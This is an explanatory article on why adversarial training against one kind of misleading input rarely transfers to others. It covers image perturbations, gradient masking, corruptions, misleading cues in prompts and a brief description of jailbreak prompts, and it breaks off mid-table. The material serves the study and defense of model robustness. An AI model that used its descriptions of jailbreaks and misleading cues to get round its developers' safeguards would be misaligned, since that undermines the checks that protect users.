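# Why training a model against one kind of misleading input rarely protects it against the next

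## What a defense is trained on, and how its reach is measured

A *misleading input* moves a model to a wrong answer without giving valid evidence for it. For example, an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories, may recognize a photograph but misname it after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. A language model may solve a problem, then switch to a different answer because the user hinted at it. The definition excludes inputs that give valid evidence because a model should change its answer when a user supplies a good reason.

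Developers can train a model to resist misleading inputs by adding examples of them, with the right answers, to the training data. This usually protects the model well against the kind of input used in training and much less against other kinds. An *attack type* is a set of misleading inputs built by one rule, such as rotating an image or suggesting an answer. *Transfer* is the improvement in a model's resistance to one attack type that results from training on another.

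### Examples of misleading inputs

The standard example of an altered image comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They altered a picture by adding a pattern about as faint as the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a later review, recounts that the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon".

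Some images mislead without anyone computing a pattern. *MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) pairs scenes such as a group of stools that look like mushrooms with nearly identical images that lack the confusing element. In the visual-illusion category, GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered 90% of the questions correctly on the normal images and 61% on the misleading ones.

In a text prompt, a *cue* is a passage that points to one answer without giving valid evidence for it. For example, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) puts the remark "I believe the best solution is B, any disagreements?" before a multiple-choice question about the product of −8 and −4. Option B is 4, but the correct answer is option C, 32. Cues can also be less direct. One cue in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased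 Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) is a black square that appears beside the correct option in every worked example but beside a wrong option in the real question.

A question with a false premise takes something untrue for granted. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) gives the example "How many eyes does the sun have?" "Does the sun have eyes?" has no false premise, because it asks whether the sun has eyes instead of assuming so. A model that answers the first question with a number *hallucinates*, meaning it confidently states something false or unsupported. Models that reason step by step before answering still have this problem. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote queries around claims such as the Great Sphinx standing east of the Nile, when it stands to the west. The reasoning models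 they tested around the turn of 2026 failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims.

An adversarial prompt is text written to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, in which the user wraps an inappropriate request in special text. The model gives the "wrong answer" when it complies with the request.

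### What an adversary may change

A *threat model* defines which changes to the input an adversary may make and how large they may be. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) expresses this as a set S of allowed changes around each input. For images, researchers usually define S by limiting the size of the change, which they measure in one of three ways. For example, if an adversary changes the brightness of an image's three pixels from 100, 150 and 200 to 103, 146 and 200, the changes are +3, −4 and 0.

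- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring signs: 4.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring signs: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.

An ℓ∞ limit of 4 lets the adversary change each of the three pixels by at most 4. An ℓ1 limit of 12 also allows a change of 4 to all three, or a change of 12 to one pixel if the others stay the same. So an ℓ∞ adversary spreads faint noise over the whole picture, while an ℓ1 adversary can concentrate its changes on a few pixels.

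The gap between the norms is much larger in real images. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors, or 150,528 numbers per image. Changing every number by 1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 1, an ℓ2 norm of about 388 and an ℓ1 norm of 150,528.

None of the three norms describes a rotation well. A picture turned by a few degrees looks the same to a person, yet many of its pixels change a lot. A threat model for rotation therefore lists the permitted angles. For elastic deformation, which bends the picture as if it lay on a rubber sheet, Kang and colleagues limited how far points in the image could move. Text has no equally standard measure of size, and S is often a collection of phrases and a rule for inserting them. Chua and colleagues trained on 64 paraphrases of a suggested answer, plus a negated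 version, and varied where the suggestion appeared in the prompt.

### Training on the worst allowed input

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to make its loss small on average. The loss L is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. *Adversarial training* replaces each input with the worst version of it that the threat model allows. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

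$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For an input x with right answer y, the inner part of the formula finds the change δ in S that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part chooses the parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses over the data as small as possible. In practice the two searches alternate. An attack finds inputs with high loss for the current model, a training step updates the model to lower that loss, and the attack starts again on the updated model.

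The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel one small step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many such steps and brings the image back into S after each one.

An early experiment on handwritten digits shows how much the search contributes. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an undefended network misread 89.4% of digits altered by their method. Training on two kinds of random noise, under the same size limit, left the error at 86.2% and 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. Random changes mostly cancel each other out, so training on them gives a model few examples that would have fooled it.

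If the loss in the formula is small for every change in S, then no allowed attack works, and Mądry and colleagues rightly treat this as a guarantee. But the formula doesn't include changes outside S, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to resist them, and any resistance to them is a by-product. Even inside S, the guarantee depends on the search, because an attack only approximates the true maximum loss. A model can end up with *gradient masking*, where it appears robust because gradient-based attacks get no useful signal from it, though some other search would still find inputs that fool it.

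With language models, developers often skip the search and train on a prepared stock of misleading prompts. They have three common ways to do so, all of which change the model's parameters:

- Supervised fine-tuning makes a given target answer to a given prompt more probable.
- Preference tuning makes the better of two answers more probable relative to the worse one.
- Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

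Several defenses against cues are forms of *consistency training*, which trains a model to behave the same with and without a cue or other irrelevant addition. Chua and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning. They record the model's answer to a question without a cue, then add a cue and fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer. This doesn't require knowing which answer is correct. One of the methods Gupta and colleagues compare uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing the cued option about as often with the cue as without it.

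### Three meanings of "held out"

To find out whether a defense works beyond its training data, researchers keep some material out of training and test the defense on it later. They call any such test a "held-out test", although the material they keep out varies a good deal.

Suppose a developer trains a model to ignore remarks like "I believe the answer is B". The easiest test attaches the same remarks to new questions, and passing it shows that the model has not simply memorized the training questions. A harder test rephrases the suggestion in ways that never occurred in training, and passing it shows that the model has learned more than a few fixed strings. Both tests use the same attack type, so to measure transfer the developer has to try one held out of training, such as planting a wrong answer in the model's own earlier turn of the conversation. Image classifiers can be tested at the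 same three levels, with new photographs, new noise patterns within the same ℓ∞ limit, and a different kind of change, such as a rotation.

Gupta and colleagues tested all three levels separately, with 465 questions absent from training, three new wordings alongside three from the training family, and five new cue types. They also moved the trained cue to other places in the prompt, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the three levels but mattered a lot. They ask that papers state whether "held-out" means new questions or new cue types, which is reasonable because an author can truthfully report a large improvement on held-out data when only the questions were new. Chua and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by measuring the trained cue and the eight held-out ones on tasks that were all absent from training, so unfamiliar tasks alone cannot explain why the defense works less well on the held-out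 cues.

### Why a control is needed

An improvement after training may have nothing to do with the misleading inputs in the training data. Any fine-tuning can change how a model formats its answers, how confident it is, or which option it favors. A model that starts to favor D, for example, will seem to resist cues that name A, B or C.

Researchers therefore fine-tune a second copy of the model in the same way but without the misleading additions. In the control that Chua and colleagues built, the copy trains on its own answers to plain questions, with the same amount of text and the same mix of answer formats. Researchers count only the improvement beyond this control as an effect of training against cues. When Gupta and colleagues ran such a control on Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, it reduced how often the model followed the trained cue by two thirds as much as the full method did.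 On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same control made the model follow cues more often. Each model needs a separate control because the effect can evidently go in either direction.

The measurement should also compare answers given with and without the cue, because models sometimes choose by chance the wrong option that the cue names. Chua and colleagues subtract the rate at which the original model picks that option when the cue is absent. Gupta and colleagues count only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue.

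### Reading a train-by-test table

Kang and colleagues present their results as a grid, with a row for each trained model and a column for each attack. The table below is a smaller grid of the same form, filled with invented numbers. Each number is the percentage of images that a classifier labels correctly under attack. The bottom row is a control trained without attacked images.

| Trained on (invented data) | Tested on noise | Tested on rotation | Tested on warping |
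|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 85 | 50 | 20 |
| Rotation | 30 | 75 | 60 |
| Warping | 40 | 42 | 70 |
| No attack (control) | 20 | 40 | 30 |

Which defense is best depends on the claim someone wants to make. Noise training has the highest score on its own attack type, 85, which supports the claim that it works against the attack it was built for. That is enough if the adversary can use no other attack. If a user expects unfamiliar attack types to turn up about equally often, the relevant figure is the average score over the two types absent from training. Rotation training has the highest average, 45, compared with 41 for warping training and 35 for noise training. If the adversary can choose among the unfamiliar types, the relevant figure is the lowest held-out score. Warping training is best on this measure with 40, compared with 30 for rotation training and 20 for noise training.

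The control and the noise-trained model both average 35 on rotation and warping, so noise training shows no transfer on average. But the noise-trained model scores 10 points higher than the control on rotation and 10 points lower on warping, and the average hides that loss. The average also depends on which attacks the researcher includes in the table, and adding one closely similar to the trained attack raises it. Adding attacks can only lower the worst score or leave it unchanged. Even the worst score covers only the attack types in the table, though, and an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs inputs against it, can use others.

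Union accuracy, the share of inputs that a model answers correctly under every attack type considered, cannot be calculated from such a table. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, distinguish the average error across attack types from the error against an adversary who picks the most damaging type for each input. Union accuracy is the success rate that corresponds to the second error. Suppose a model scores 50% against noise and 50% against rotation. Its union accuracy is 50% if both attacks defeat the same half of the images, but zero if they defeat opposite halves. The table would show the same scores in both cases, so researchers have to record the outcome of every attack on every image.

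The columns are also comparable only if the attacks are similarly strong. The 20 for noise training under warping might mean that noise training transfers badly, or that the experimenter chose a strong warp. When Kang and colleagues deliberately chose mismatched ranges of attack size, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results. They recommend testing each attack over a range of sizes. At the smallest size, a model trained against the attack should be about as accurate as one trained on unaltered images. At the largest, the attack should either cut accuracy substantially even after training against it or alter the images enough to confuse people.

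Tests that use text also need to specify how strongly the user asserts a false claim. Sathyanathan and colleagues phrased each claim at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for a report confirming it. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, rejected 69% of false claims when the user mildly assumed them and 30% when the user demanded the report, so a single result labeled "false premises" could have been either number.

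## Image classifiers trained against one perturbation

Suppose a classifier has to tell two species of bird apart, and one species has a bright spot on its wing and slightly darker plumage. Either *feature* is enough to identify most of the birds. An adversary who may change every pixel by a tiny amount can lighten the plumage but cannot hide the spot, while one who may repaint a few pixels can hide the spot but barely change the plumage's average shade. Researchers call both kinds of change *perturbations*. Training against tiny changes to every pixel makes the classifier rely more on the spot, which leaves it more exposed to repainting.

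### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh made this argument precise with artificial data, using a model from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong feature x₀ and d weak features:

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1)$$

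The strong feature corresponds to the wing spot, and the weak features correspond to the plumage. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted toward the label by a small amount η.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 50.8% of the time, barely better than chance. But the sum of all 10,000 features has a mean of 200 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that answers with the sign of the sum is wrong only when the sum falls more than two standard deviations short of its mean, so it is right about 97.7% of the time.

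Suppose an ℓ∞ adversary can change every feature by up to 0.04. If the label is +1, the adversary subtracts 0.04 from each weak feature, which moves its mean from 0.02 to −0.02. The mean of the sum drops from 200 to −200, and accuracy falls to about 2.3%. An ℓ1 adversary with a total budget of 2 barely affects this classifier, because it can lower the sum by at most 2.

A classifier that uses only x₀ has the opposite weakness. A change of 0.04 turns a 1 into 0.96, which has the same sign, but the ℓ1 adversary can use its whole budget on x₀ and turn 1 into −1. The table assumes that x₀ matches the label 95% of the time.

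| Classifier | Accuracy without attack (%) | ℓ∞ change of 0.04 | ℓ1 change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the summed weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 |
| Sign of x₀ alone | 95 | 95 | 0 |

Theorem 1 shows that no classifier can do well against both perturbations when the ℓ∞ limit is 2η and the ℓ1 limit is 2. Every classifier's two error rates average at least 1/2, and always answering +1 already achieves 1/2.

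The proof is short. Consider inputs whose strong feature points to +1 while their weak features point to −1. An ℓ∞ adversary can make them from inputs labeled +1, by shifting the weak features. An ℓ1 adversary can make them from inputs labeled −1, by reversing x₀. The two batches have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell which batch an input came from. If it answers +1 on 70% of these inputs, it is right on 70% of the ℓ∞ batch and on 30% of the ℓ1 batch. The same reasoning applies to the mirror-image inputs, whose strong feature points to −1. Putting both cases together gives

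$$\Pr[\text{correct under the } \ell_\infty \text{ change}] + \Pr[\text{correct under the } \ell_1 \text{ change}] = 1$$

These are only two of the changes that the adversaries may make, so the true worst-case accuracies add up to 1 at most.

### Rotations, and mixtures of attacks

Theorem 2 is a similar result for small rotations and shifts of the picture. Here the features lie on a grid, like pixels, and x₀ varies around y instead of taking only two values. Rearranging the weak features makes no difference because they all have the same distribution, but moving x₀ puts a weak feature in the position where the classifier relies on finding x₀. If the picture can shift by up to three pixels in each direction, x₀ can land in any of N = 49 positions. A classifier can avoid this problem by ignoring all 49 positions and adding up the other features, but then a small ℓ∞ change defeats it. The average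 error against the two attacks is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), so the classifier is forced closer to random guessing as N grows.

An adversary can also mix attacks, for example by using half of an ℓ∞ budget and half of an ℓ1 budget on the same input. This mixture doesn't help against a linear classifier, which adds up its features with fixed weights. The damage from each kind of noise grows in proportion to its budget, so half of one plus half of the other never does more damage than the full amount of the more damaging one. Mixing noise with rotation can help, because half a rotation may be enough to move x₀ to a place where the classifier gives it little weight, which leaves half of the budget for noise. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for linear classifiers that give x₀ the most weight, mixing rotation with ℓ∞ noise is strictly stronger than choosing between them. Good union accuracy therefore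 doesn't guarantee robustness against an adversary who combines the attacks.

### How far the theorems reach

The result depends on the sizes of the attacks and on the data having only one strong feature. With an ℓ1 limit below 1, the adversary cannot reverse x₀, and the classifier that uses x₀ alone keeps its 95% accuracy against both attacks. If the data had five independent strong features, each right 95% of the time, an ℓ1 change of 2 could reverse only one of them, and a majority vote of the five would be correct on about 98% of inputs under either attack.

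A photograph of a dog contains many partly redundant features, so the theorems cannot show that a trade-off is unavoidable for photographs. Tramèr and Boneh describe distributions like theirs as much simpler than real data. They hypothesize that current models are vulnerable because the models learn superficial statistics that share some properties with these distributions. Experiments are needed to determine whether real classifiers show the same trade-off.

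### Transfer that works better in one direction

Tramèr and Boneh ran such experiments on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small color pictures in ten classes. The ℓ∞ adversary could change each of a picture's 3,072 numbers by up to 4 brightness steps out of 255. The ℓ1 adversary could make changes totaling at most 2,000 steps. They tested each model on 1,000 images, so differences of two or three percentage points mean little.

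| Trained on | Accuracy without attack (%) | Under ℓ∞ | Under ℓ1 | Union of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |

The model trained against ℓ∞ noise resists it on 71.0% of images, but it resists both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on only 16.4% (its union accuracy). The ℓ1-trained model does much better, resisting ℓ∞ attacks on 53.4% of images without having been trained on them. An ℓ∞ attack that moves every number by 4 steps has an ℓ1 norm of 12,288, about six times the limit used in this model's training, so its resistance extends well beyond the changes that training covered.

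The size and direction of this effect do not follow from Theorem 1, which treats the two attacks alike. Under its assumptions, no classifier can beat guessing on both attacks, but the ℓ1-trained model does so by a wide margin on CIFAR10. The theorem gives a reason why resistance can fail to transfer, while the table shows that a good deal of it can still transfer on real images. Training on both attacks together raises union accuracy further, though not as far as it would without a trade-off.

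Rotation is a harder case, in which the adversary could turn each picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. The ℓ∞-trained model's union accuracy over noise and rotation was 8.7%, while a model without any adversarial training classified 5.9% of the rotated pictures correctly. Training against rotations left accuracy under ℓ∞ noise at 0.0%, the same as with no defense. Rotation and faint noise probably share fewer useful features than two kinds of pixel noise do.

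### False transfer from gradient masking

High accuracy under an attack the model wasn't trained against can also come from gradient masking, because a loss that is flat almost everywhere can still rise sharply nearby. The clearest example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which most pixels are fully black (0) or fully white (1).

When researchers train a model on MNIST against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, its first layer learns *threshold filters*. For a pixel value x, such a filter computes

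$$\max(0,\; \alpha(x - 0.3))$$

with a positive constant α. The output is zero for every pixel darker than 0.3. An ℓ∞ adversary can raise a black pixel to 0.3 but no further, so the filter stays at zero and the attack has no effect on it. Other filters switch on at 0.7 and protect the white pixels in the same way. This is a cheap and effective defense against the attack in training: the model classifies 91.1% of digits correctly under it.

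An ℓ2 adversary is allowed to change a few pixels by much more than 0.3, which would switch some filters on and could easily change the classification. But a gradient-based attack starts from black pixels, where the filter's output stays at zero under any small change. The gradient is then also zero, so it doesn't show which pixels to brighten.

Tramèr and Boneh used the Boundary Attack, which relies only on the model's answers and not its gradients, to expose the problem. The last column of the table below counts a digit as correct only if the model withstands every ℓ2 attack they tried, including one not shown in the table.

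| Trained on | Accuracy under ℓ2 PGD (%) | Under the Boundary Attack | Under all ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 11.0 | 31.0 | 8.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| ℓ2 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |

Training on ℓ∞ perturbations gives little protection against ℓ2 ones. Under the full set of ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ∞-trained model is only about 3 points better than a model with no defense. Under PGD alone, it appears even more robust than a model trained on ℓ2 perturbations. More steps or restarts would not have helped PGD much, since the test already used 100 steps and 40 random restarts. The Boundary Attack is stronger than PGD against the ℓ∞-trained model, but PGD is stronger against the other two models, so a test of transfer needs both kinds of attack.

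The last row shows that the ℓ2-trained model could have reached a lower training loss by learning thresholds, because thresholds defeat the gradient-based attack used in its training. Training instead produced a solution with a higher loss that works far better in practice. The outcome of adversarial training therefore depends partly on which solution the search happens to reach, and the training loss is not enough to tell whether that solution is sound.

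On CIFAR10, there is good evidence of a real failure to transfer from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. Gradient-based ℓ1 attacks reduced the ℓ∞-trained model's accuracy to under 20%, while a gradient-free one left it at 52.7%, the reverse of the pattern on MNIST. The evidence for transfer in the other direction is weaker, because the ℓ1-trained model's 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack was measured only with PGD, and a different attack might lower it.

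### Thirty-two attacks on larger photographs

Testing only small images and one attack size could misrepresent how transfer works, so Kang and colleagues used full-size photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and 32 attacks. These were ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, elastic and JPEG attacks, each at six or seven sizes, with each size double the last. JPEG compression represents an image as numbers that correspond to patterns of different fineness, and the JPEG attack limits how much those numbers change. In every attack, the adversary tried to make the model choose a specific wrong class, picked at random. This is harder than making it choose any wrong class, so the accuracies are not comparable with those on CIFAR10.

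Training against large elastic deformations generally improved accuracy on those deformations but reduced it on all the other attacks. A developer who tested only the trained attack would have missed this harm. The harm depended on the size of the trained attack as well as its type, so testing other attacks only after training on small deformations would have missed it too.

Kang and colleagues also compared ℓ2 with ℓ∞ training at five matched pairs of perturbation sizes. The ℓ2-trained models were slightly less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks and more accurate under all the others. They took this as some evidence that ℓ2 is the better attack to train against, though most work at the time used ℓ∞.

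Two weaknesses of the attacks make the positive results less certain than the negative ones. All five attack types use gradients, so none of them would expose gradient masking. And Tramèr and Boneh found that the algorithm behind the ℓ1 attack raised an undefended model's loss much less than their own ℓ1 attack did, so part of the apparent resistance to ℓ1 may come from a weak search. Kang and colleagues were not confident that their elastic attack came close to the worst deformation, even with 100 steps. A weak search can make a model seem more robust than it is, but it cannot explain why accuracy fell on all the other attack types after elastic training.

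### Noise, blur and other corruptions

Many images mislead classifiers without any adversary because of camera noise, motion blur, or low contrast from fog. Researchers call these changes *corruptions*. Since nobody searches for the worst case, gradient masking is not a concern, and if robustness to one corruption doesn't transfer to another, the cause must be what the model learned.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of the same network from scratch on 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair, using a single kind of image for each copy. Each copy far outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on. The training helped slightly with a few other distortions and hurt performance on others.

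The most striking pair was uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look similarly grainy to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance (1 in 16, or about 6%) on the other. Training on a wider variety of distortions barely helped. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on eight distortions at once and left out one kind of noise, its accuracy on the missing noise was 11–14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained specifically on that noise.

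Networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion did better than networks trained on a single distortion, even on some distortions absent from training. This improvement may have come from longer training rather than from the second distortion. The mixed networks had trained for twice as long, and a network trained on uniform noise alone also improved when it was trained for longer.

People coped better than ordinary networks with most of these distortions, although they had not practiced on them either. A visual system can therefore be broadly robust, even if training on a list of distortions does not produce that robustness.

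### Transfer between similar corruptions

Even if robustness transfers poorly between two kinds of noise, it might transfer well between changes that affect a network similarly. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested this idea in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They first trained models on randomly transformed images, none of which had motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Models trained on geometric transformations did much better than a model trained on clean images, while color transformations gave no gain. The training method overlaid several transformed copies of each image, and slightly shifted copies overlaid this way look like a blur.

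To measure similarity, they took a network trained in the ordinary way and recorded how a transformation changes the activity in its last hidden layer, averaged over many images. Call this average change f. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a}\; \lVert f(a) - \bar{f}_c \rVert$$

where a runs over 100,000 transformations sampled from the training scheme and f̄_c is the average of f over samples of the corruption. The formula uses the closest training example instead of the typical one, because rare examples turn out to be enough. In a test on mixtures of motion blur and *impulse noise*, which scatters bright pixels over the image, error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the training mixture was almost zero.

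Mintun and colleagues then trained models with 512 schemes, one for every subset of nine basic transformations. Schemes closer to a corruption generally handled it better. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in a standard benchmark, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that both put the schemes in the same order. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much from image to image.

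The practical consequence is that a good benchmark score may reflect a resemblance between the training images and the benchmark. To check this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, kept the 10 least similar to those in the ImageNet benchmark, and set their severity so that a model with standard training did about equally badly on the old and new sets. Two published training methods show how much can change:

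| Training method | Error on old corruptions (%) | Error on new corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix (mixtures of common transformations) | 49.2 | 52.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on the old set of corruptions, each about 9 points better than standard training. On the new set, Patch Gaussian's advantage shrinks to about 1 point and AugMix's to about 5. Several models that do not rely mainly on transformed training images for robustness showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions are probably not just harder.

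This may explain the result for the two kinds of noise that looked alike to people. The similarity that matters is in how the network processes them, and human judgment may be a poor guide to that. The distance measure is also imperfect. It placed one new type of noise far from everything in the old benchmark, yet every method in the ImageNet comparison clearly improved performance on that noise.

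### A conflicting result on natural changes

Other experiments showed much broader transfer. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) trained networks on random versions of six natural changes: elastic deformation, occlusion by a large dot, wavy distortion, Gaussian noise, color saturation and blur. They scaled each change, as well as an ℓ∞ attack, to lower an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

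Training on any of the six natural changes improved accuracy on the adversarial images. It recovered the whole 10-point loss on two collections, of birds and of cars, and reduced the loss to 2–3 points on two others. Training on elastic changes, occlusion or waves also helped with most of the other natural changes, although Gaussian noise was a frequent exception. Adversarial training, however, often made accuracy on the natural changes worse, in some cases doubling the loss. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2021), a larger follow-up, reports the same asymmetry on most of six image collections. The exceptions were the two with broad classes such as "airplane" or "cat", where adversarial training helped against every natural change on one collection and some of them on the other.

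These findings seem to contradict the harm from elastic training on ImageNet, but the two groups trained on different kinds of deformation. Kang and colleagues searched for the worst deformations and saw the harm when these were large. Gulshad and colleagues used small, random deformations that lowered accuracy by 10 points. Mild, random deformations may well help a network learn object shape in general, while large adversarial ones make it stop using features it needs elsewhere.

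The claim about adversarial images is weaker. An attack that lowers an undefended network's accuracy by 10 points is very mild compared with the CIFAR10 attack that took an undefended model from 95.7% to zero. The 2020 paper also does not state whether the adversarial images were recomputed for each retrained network. If the images made for the original network were reused, almost any retraining could restore accuracy, because such images exploit the weaknesses of one set of parameters. That would fit the similar recovery after six very different kinds of training. The transfer among natural changes does not have this problem and is more believable.

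### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In recent work, as in the older experiments, a defense is strongest close to its training conditions, but the results give no fixed ranking of which attack is best to train on. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports a large test in which models were trained on one attack and tested on twelve. Here are the results for three of the attacks, along with the average and the union over all twelve. The spatial attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colors.

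| Trained on | Accuracy without attack (%) | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Spatial | Average of 12 | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 46.0 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 84.5 | 81.7 | 58.4 | 43.5 | 61.7 | 13.2 |
| Spatial | 83.3 | 77.6 | 1.5 | 69.8 | 45.3 | 1.0 |

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), ℓ∞ training transfers much better than ℓ2 training, the opposite of what Kang and colleagues found. The sizes of the attacks probably explain the difference. The ℓ2 attack lowers the ℓ2-trained model's accuracy by only 6 points, while the ℓ∞ attack lowers the ℓ∞-trained model's by 26. The ℓ∞-trained model was trained against a much stronger attack, so the comparison is weak evidence about the norms themselves. The averages also overstate how robust the models are, since some of the twelve attacks are weak. Adding artificial snow, for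 example, lowers each model's accuracy by less than 2 points. Against an adversary who can choose among all twelve attacks, even the best of the three models classifies only about one image in eight correctly.

Robustness also depends on perturbation size within a single attack type. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10 models trained at one perturbation size degrade substantially when tested at another. A single network given the expected size as an extra input did better than the separately trained models in every matched comparison. Researchers have also broadened their tests. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), for example, uses 23 types of perturbation on six datasets.

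Vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them, usually contain an image encoder that converts the picture into numbers for the language model. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compared adversarially trained encoders with the ordinary version of CLIP, an OpenAI encoder trained on images and their captions. When the models captioned corrupted photographs, those using ordinary CLIP did best for every type of corruption. The paper attributes the loss mainly to adversarial fine-tuning, which it says compromises the encoder's original ability to generalize. Gulshad and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training often hurts performance on natural changes.

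The harm seems to depend on how the encoder was made robust. In *Robust-LLaVA*, an encoder with large-scale adversarial training held up better than encoders that only had adversarial fine-tuning. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found two encoders that beat the other robust ones on all corruption types, in captioning and in two question-answering tasks. Both papers measure the percentage by which a score falls between the mildest and the most severe corruption. This measure can favor a worse model. A model that falls from 100 to 80 loses 20%, while one that falls from 50 to 45 loses only 10%, even though the first scores higher at both levels. Rankings by this measure should therefore include the scores.

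Resistance can also fail to carry over to new classes of object, even if the attack stays the same. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied a defense for CLIP that leaves the model unchanged and adversarially trains only a few vectors, which replace the words "a photo of a" before each class name. They trained the vectors on half of the classes in each of 11 datasets and tested them on both halves, with the same ℓ∞ limit throughout. They compared this defense with TeCoA, a version of CLIP that had been adversarially fine-tuned earlier but not trained on these particular classes.

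| Model | Trained classes: no attack (%) | Trained classes: under attack | New classes: no attack | New classes: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 44.5 | 14.6 | 42.2 | 16.1 |
| Adversarially trained vectors | 58.6 | 27.4 | 30.1 | 11.0 |

TeCoA's scores show that the new classes are not harder to defend. The trained vectors nearly double accuracy under attack on the classes used in training and lower it on the others. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues attribute the drop to "pseudo-robust features", shortcuts that defeat the attack on the trained classes but have little to do with what the objects look like. In one dataset, the gap between the loss with and without an attack widened on new classes as training went on, which supports their explanation.

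But much of the decline on new classes occurs because the trained vectors make the model worse at recognizing those classes even without an attack, and an image the model already gets wrong cannot count as robust. Dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy without it gives roughly 36% for the trained vectors on new classes and 38% for TeCoA. On the trained classes, the figures are 47% and 33%. By this measure, the training made the model more robust on the classes it covered and left its robustness on new classes about the same.

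## Language models trained to resist one misleading cue

A reading-comprehension model answers a question about a paragraph by picking out a few of the paragraph's words. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, misled such models by adding a sentence to the paragraph that resembled the question but was about something else. For example, they added "Tanzania is curbing corruption" to a paragraph used for a question about how Kenya curbs corruption, and the model answered "corruption".

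Jia and Liang then trained a model called BiDAF on paragraphs with such sentences at the end. The false answers followed a fixed scheme that used "Jeff Dean" for any person. For a second test, they put the sentence at the beginning of the paragraph and changed the false answers, with "Charles Babbage" replacing "Jeff Dean". The table gives F1 scores, which measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

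| Test paragraphs | Ordinary training (F1) | Trained with added sentences (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 75.8 | 75.1 |
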